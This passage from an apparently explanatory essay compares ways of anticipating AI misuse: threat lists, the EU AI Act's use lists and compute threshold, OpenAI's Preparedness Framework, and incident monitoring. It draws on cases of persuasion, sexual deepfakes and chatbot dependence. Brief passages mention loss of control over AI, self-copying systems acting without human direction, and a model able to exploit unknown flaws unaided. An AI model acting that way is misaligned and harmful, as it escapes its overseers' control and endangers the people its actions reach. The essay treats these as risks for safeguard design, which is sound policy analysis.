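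The experiment doesn't show that AI persuasion is harmless. A company could train a model to be more persuasive instead of only instructing it to be, or could influence users on many topics at once. A 1-point effect, if real, could also decide a close election. But a forecast of chatbots' political effect based only on persuasion tests would have been about ten times too high in this case. The capability forecast was right, and the error would have come from misjudging how often the relevant conversations happen and what a chatbot can say in them without the persuasion being obvious.

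### Harms that received less early attention

While researchers worried about fake videos of politicians, most people who made deepfakes were making pornography. In their 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues describe how Reddit users had begun putting other people's faces into adult videos in late 2017. But they treat the videos mainly as an early sign that people would stop believing what they see, not as a serious harm to the women in them. None of the report's 19 scenarios is about sexual images.

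In January 2018, a month before the report appeared, the journalist Samantha Cole had already written that people were making sexual deepfake videos of their friends and classmates. Later that year the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron discussed sexual exploitation alongside the dangers to elections and national security. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic. Some people had therefore mentioned this use, but many misjudged its importance, as happened with online chat in the Elon collection.

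Cheaper tools then made the problem much larger. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026. This number isn't directly comparable with the 200 or so political ads, because millions of people may see one ad. But a victim of a sexual deepfake can suffer serious harm even if only her classmates see it, so the maker largely avoids the difficulties of persuading people and reaching a large audience, which limited political fakes. A threat model based only on how realistic AI videos would become could not have shown this difference.

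The early attention to politics may also have affected safeguards. Reddit and some pornography sites began to remove deepfakes in early 2018, and Brundage and colleagues thought this had probably slowed their spread. But the United States had no federal law against publishing sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent until May 2025. People recognised the harm early, but their warnings may have failed to prevent it because too few of those who could have reduced it treated it as urgent.

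Dependence on chatbots is a less certain case because it is harder to measure and its causes are unclear. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of strong emotional attachment to it. Earlier that year, researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but they had chosen how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it.

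Researchers also forecast this harm early. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT built a simple chatbot called ELIZA in the 1960s and was disturbed by how quickly people became attached to it. In 1976 he wrote that even brief contact with such a program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". In 2021, a year before ChatGPT, researchers at DeepMind listed 21 risks of language models, including the risk that people would treat the models as human and rely on them too much.

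This harm was outside the scope of the 2018 report, which covered only cases in which somebody uses AI, or breaks into an AI system, to undermine someone else's security. When a lonely person talks to a chatbot all night, there is no attacker, and the company that runs the chatbot may intend only to make it pleasant to use.

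## Building threat models when uses are hard to foresee

Early lists of AI misuse left out some harms and gave others little attention, so people who design safeguards have to decide how much to rely on such lists. They can keep a list of expected uses and update it, base safeguards on what a model can do, or watch for real incidents and react quickly.

| Design | What its authors have to know | What triggers a safeguard | How it fails |
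|---|---|---|---|
| List of expected uses | What people will do with AI | Someone offers or uses AI for a listed purpose | A harmful use is missing from the list |
| Capability threshold | What a model can do, and which capabilities are dangerous | A test result, or the amount of computing used in training | Nobody tracks the capability that matters, or nobody misuses the one they track |
| Incident monitoring | What has already gone wrong | A report of harm, or a suspicious pattern of use | The harm stays hidden, or the first incident is a catastrophe |

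Suppose a company has built a model that can copy anyone's voice from a short recording. If it works from a list of expected misuses, it might block copies of politicians. If it uses a capability threshold, it might restrict all voice copying once the copies fool most listeners. If it relies on monitoring, it would release the model and look for complaints. Criminals then use copied voices to phone parents and pretend to be their children. The list does nothing to stop them. The threshold stops many of them, but also restricts people who have lost their voice and want to speak with a copy of it. Monitoring protects later targets but not the first victims, because the company acts only after it receives complaints.

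### The EU's list and its threshold

The European Union's AI Act contains both a list of uses and a capability threshold. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, by their capabilities. These are the main dates after the amendments of July 2026:

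| Rule | Trigger | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on eight practices, such as social scoring | Use | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Capability or training compute | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Use | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III | Use | 2 December 2027 |
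| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | Use | 2 August 2028 |

Annex III covers eight areas and names specific uses within each, according to a 2026 document from the Council of the European Union. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores people for credit. Lawmakers postponed these rules partly because the organisations writing the technical standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard came out only in October 2026. A list can therefore be slow to take effect even when it names the right uses.

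The European Commission will be able to add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only if they fall within the eight existing areas and are at least as risky as the uses already listed. The rule, copied online in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 7*, requires the Commission to consider how widely a system has been used or is likely to be used, and whether it has already caused harm. A use that has already spread is easier to assess on these criteria than one that nobody has tried. A chatbot that keeps lonely adults company doesn't seem to fit any of the eight areas, so the Commission probably couldn't add it however much harm it did.

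The bans are even harder to extend, because the Commission has no power to add one itself. The original Act did not ban sexual deepfakes. Lawmakers added that ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing the "widespread use" of AI systems that make such images. The ban took effect 28 months after the Act entered into force. Poor foresight can't explain this delay, since the use was well known before the Commission proposed the Act in 2021.

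The new ban covers systems that companies sell for making such images, and general image generators if this misuse is reasonably foreseeable and the company has no adequate safeguards against it. Companies may still develop the underlying ability to generate images. The law therefore names one harmful use but makes companies look for the different ways people could bring it about.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models do not depend on a named use. Stricter rules apply to models with "high-impact capabilities". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a law firm's copy of part of the Act's introduction, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The EU presumes that a model has them if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Article 51* shows that this threshold still applied after the July 2026 amendments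 and that the Commission can change it. A company can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities don't pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

Training compute is easy to measure, and a company knows it before anyone has tested the model or judged who might misuse it. But it is a rough guide to danger. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice on safety assumed that the strictest rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years. The threshold can also miss dangerous models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*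 (2024) notes that a less advanced model may pose a systemic risk because of, for example, its reach or the software built around it. The Commission can bring such a model under the rules, but only after someone notices it.

### The guess inside a capability threshold

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the stricter rules. Companies that sign it promise to define levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one level that their models haven't reached. They must do this for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Whoever chose these four had to guess which capabilities people would use to do great harm.

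Company thresholds contain similar guesses. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives "novices" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. To set this threshold, OpenAI had to decide that beginners are a likely source of attacks and that known threats are dangerous enough to matter. If the real danger were experts working faster, a model could save one of them six months of work without reaching this threshold. A separate "Critical" threshold covers experts, but only for highly dangerous new threats.

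OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for it to lead to severe harm.
- Tests can measure capabilities closely related to that harm.
- The harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- People could not cause the same harm, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

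Only the second criterion is mainly about testing. The others depend on what people would do with the capability and what the consequences would be. Sexual deepfakes would probably not meet the third criterion, because they harm many people severely but usually one at a time. A company could measure its image generator perfectly and still have no reason under this framework to restrict it, though the company's other policies may give it one.

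#### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first framework covered persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. Its recent models had by then reached "medium" risk for persuasion (Axios, *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, 2025), so a lack of capability does not explain the removal.

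OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria, which cover only severe harm as defined above, and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead rely on its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It therefore replaced a capability threshold for persuasion with restrictions on listed uses and monitoring.

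Fortune (2025) quotes a critic who called OpenAI's decision a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it was reasonable, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and that its danger is less clear-cut than that of AI helping with a biological or cyber attack. The critic was right about the capability, since Hackenburg and colleagues later found AI more persuasive than champion debaters. But Velez and colleagues found that hidden persuasion had very little effect in ordinary use, which partly supports OpenAI's view of the consequences. Neither result shows whether a more determined campaign could do severe harm.

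A risk can be large even if it is hard to test for, and a rule that covers only measurable risks will tend to leave out the ones people understand least. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a broader version of this objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that it is a doomed approach to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail". He is thinking especially of AI systems that act and copy themselves without human direction. OpenAI did keep that danger on a second list of "research categories", for which it is still developing threat models and tests, but persuasion is not on that list either.

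The EU's Code, by contrast, includes harmful manipulation among its four risks, and Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for it five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, which has a section on harmful manipulation, to show how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law. The models' persuasive ability can't explain why the companies and the EU treated persuasion so differently. They seem to disagree about how it is likely to be used and what harm it is likely to do, or about how to manage that use and harm.

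### When a threshold is worth its false alarms

The main argument for capability thresholds is that one safeguard can cover many misuses, including some that nobody has named. A model that refuses to help break into computers refuses blackmailers, spies and bored teenagers alike. A threshold can also take effect before anyone is hurt. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. That threshold includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, so no one had to guess which systems an attacker would choose.

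But "cannot rule out" is a much weaker statement than "has", and a company that acts on it will sometimes restrict a model unnecessarily. Even a capable model may not be misused, because potential attackers may lack a motive, prefer an older method or face some other obstacle. Armed groups mostly kept human drone pilots, for example. OpenAI takes such obstacles into account for nuclear weapons, which it moved to its research categories partly because a builder needs fissile material and specialised equipment that a chatbot can't supply. Another reason was that OpenAI can't fully study the subject without classified information.

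How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the cost of the safeguard. If *p* is the yearly chance of a misuse, *H* the harm it would do, *e* the share of that harm the safeguard would prevent and *C* the safeguard's yearly cost, then the safeguard is worth having when

*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*

Suppose a safeguard costs legitimate researchers $10 million a year in lost time and would prevent half of the $1 billion in damage that the misuse would do. It is worth having if the chance of misuse is above 2% a year (10 / 500). At 5%, it would prevent an average of $25 million in damage a year, and at 0.2% only $1 million. The safeguard may therefore be sensible even if the misuse will probably never happen, and most alarms of this kind will be false.

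The formula also includes *p*, a forecast of use, although a threshold was supposed to make such forecasts unnecessary. The threshold does make the forecast easier, because *p* can cover every harmful use of the capability instead of just one. But experience may not give a good estimate of *p*, because a few years without an attack are weak evidence about the chance of a rare one.

Thresholds also depend on capability forecasts, because safeguards take time to build. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra only the night before the announcement, using test results from the previous few days. Companies that sign the EU's Code have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level they have reached. Forecasts of AI test scores have often been too low, so a company that starts work on safeguards at the predicted time may start too late. Google DeepMind reduces this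 problem by applying some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound, because users may later get more out of a model than its testers did.

### What monitoring can and can't catch

Monitoring depends least on foresight. OpenAI learned about the spam for dubious medical products by watching what GPT-3's customers did, not by predicting it. The EU's Code requires companies to keep looking after release, and its suggestions include reading public forums, checking known malware and collecting complaints from users. When a company learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it has a limited number of days to send a first report:

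| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadline starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the harm. After a cyberattack, investigators may find evidence in the company's records. If a person slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot, there may never be a single event that counts as an incident. Developers also can't monitor models that criminals have downloaded.

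Incident reports also come too late for a harm that happens all at once. OpenAI calls past experience an important source of information about existing risks, but argues that new and severe risks may require safeguards against harms that have never occurred. This is a good argument for a threshold on biological weapons, but a weaker one for spam, because the first thousand messages do little harm and a company can learn from them.

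### How much harm would each design prevent?

An illustrative example shows how the choice depends on the share of misuse that people fail to foresee. Suppose that without safeguards, misuse of AI would cause 100 units of harm, and that half of it would come from uses outside the expected list. The designs work as follows:

- Safeguards for specific uses prevent 80% of the harm from listed uses and none of the rest.
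- General safeguards on dangerous capabilities prevent 60% of the harm that relies on those capabilities. All listed misuse relies on them, but only two thirds of unlisted misuse does, because nobody can be sure of tracking the right ones.
- Early detection prevents 40% of the harm from listed uses and 20% from unlisted ones, which take longer to recognise.

If *u* is the share of harm from unlisted uses, the amounts prevented are

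Specific safeguards: 80 × (1 − *u*)

General safeguards: 60 × (1 − *u*) + 40 × *u*

Early detection: 40 × (1 − *u*) + 20 × *u*

The 40 in the second line is two thirds of 60. The last column in this table assumes that the designs work independently, so that each prevents the same share of whatever the others miss:

| Share of harm outside the list | Specific safeguards | General safeguards | Early detection | All together |
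|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72 | 58 | 38 | 91 |
| 25% | 60 | 55 | 35 | 84 |
| 50% | 40 | 50 | 30 | 74 |
| 75% | 20 | 45 | 25 | 63 |

If people foresee nearly all misuse, specific safeguards are the best single choice. General safeguards prevent more harm than specific ones once a third of the harm comes from unforeseen misuse, and early detection prevents more than specific safeguards once two thirds does. If half the harm comes from unforeseen misuse, a company that already has specific safeguards would raise the harm prevented from 40 units to 66 by adding general safeguards, or to 54 by adding early detection.

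The result depends on the other numbers too. If half the harm were unlisted and only a third of unlisted misuse relied on a tracked capability, general safeguards would prevent 40 units, no more than the list would. If 60 of the 100 units came from one sudden attack, early detection could prevent only about 12 units instead of 30. The example also leaves out the burden that general safeguards place on everyone who wants the capability for a good reason. Specific safeguards may therefore still be preferable where the misuse is well known.

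No study discussed here has measured *u* for AI. Someone could estimate it by taking a threat model published in, say, 2023, collecting the serious incidents since then, and working out how much of the harm came from uses missing from the threat model. The estimate would depend on how broadly those uses were worded, as it does when people search old forecasts for omissions.

### Practices worth adopting, and how well people have tested them

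A threat model can include a separate probability for each link between a capability and a harm. Suppose a developer gives a 95% chance that by the end of 2027 free software will copy a voice from ten seconds of speech. If it does, she gives a 60% chance that European police will record more than 10,000 frauds with copied voices that year. If they do, she gives a 30% chance that the losses will exceed €100 million. The chance of all three is about 17%. In 2028, she can check each forecast, scoring the later ones only if the earlier events happened. If the frauds occur but losses are small, she can correct her estimate of the harm without changing her view of the technology.

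She should also consider other ways the same harm could happen. For instance, a few very large thefts from companies could push losses from copied voices above €100 million without 10,000 recorded cases.

Reserving a category for unlisted uses would keep some money and staff free for surprises. OpenAI's first framework included a process for finding "unknown unknowns", and the EU's Code requires companies to look for risks beyond the four it names and to do open-ended testing of models. A developer could go further by estimating the category's share of expected harm, such as 40%, and comparing that estimate each year with the share of actual incidents missing from its list.

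| Practice | Evidence | Tested on forecasts of AI misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| A separate probability for each link | Velez and colleagues' results show afterwards which link was weak | No |
| Several routes to each harm | It follows from the rules of probability | No |
| A reserved category for unlisted uses | OpenAI found unexpected misuse of GPT-3 | No |
| Dated predictions | Brooks's list and the AI Digest survey show that they can be scored | Only roughly, with scenarios from 2018 |
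| Scoring on a fixed schedule | Brooks and the State of AI Report do it every year | No |

Most of the evidence for putting dates on forecasts and scoring them regularly shows that these practices reveal errors, not that they improve forecasts. Benchmark forecasts improved in the year after Steinhardt's first scoring, but forecasters had also seen a year of rapid progress, which may explain the improvement.

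The framework reviews that the EU's Code requires at least every 12 months are a convenient time for companies to do the scoring, because they must also consider how they expect people to use their models over the next 12 months. However, the Code requires estimated dates only for capabilities, so a company can describe expected use too vaguely for anyone to score. The Code also calls for a safety margin that allows for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Companies can't work out that accuracy for misuse forecasts until someone has recorded dated forecasts and checked them.
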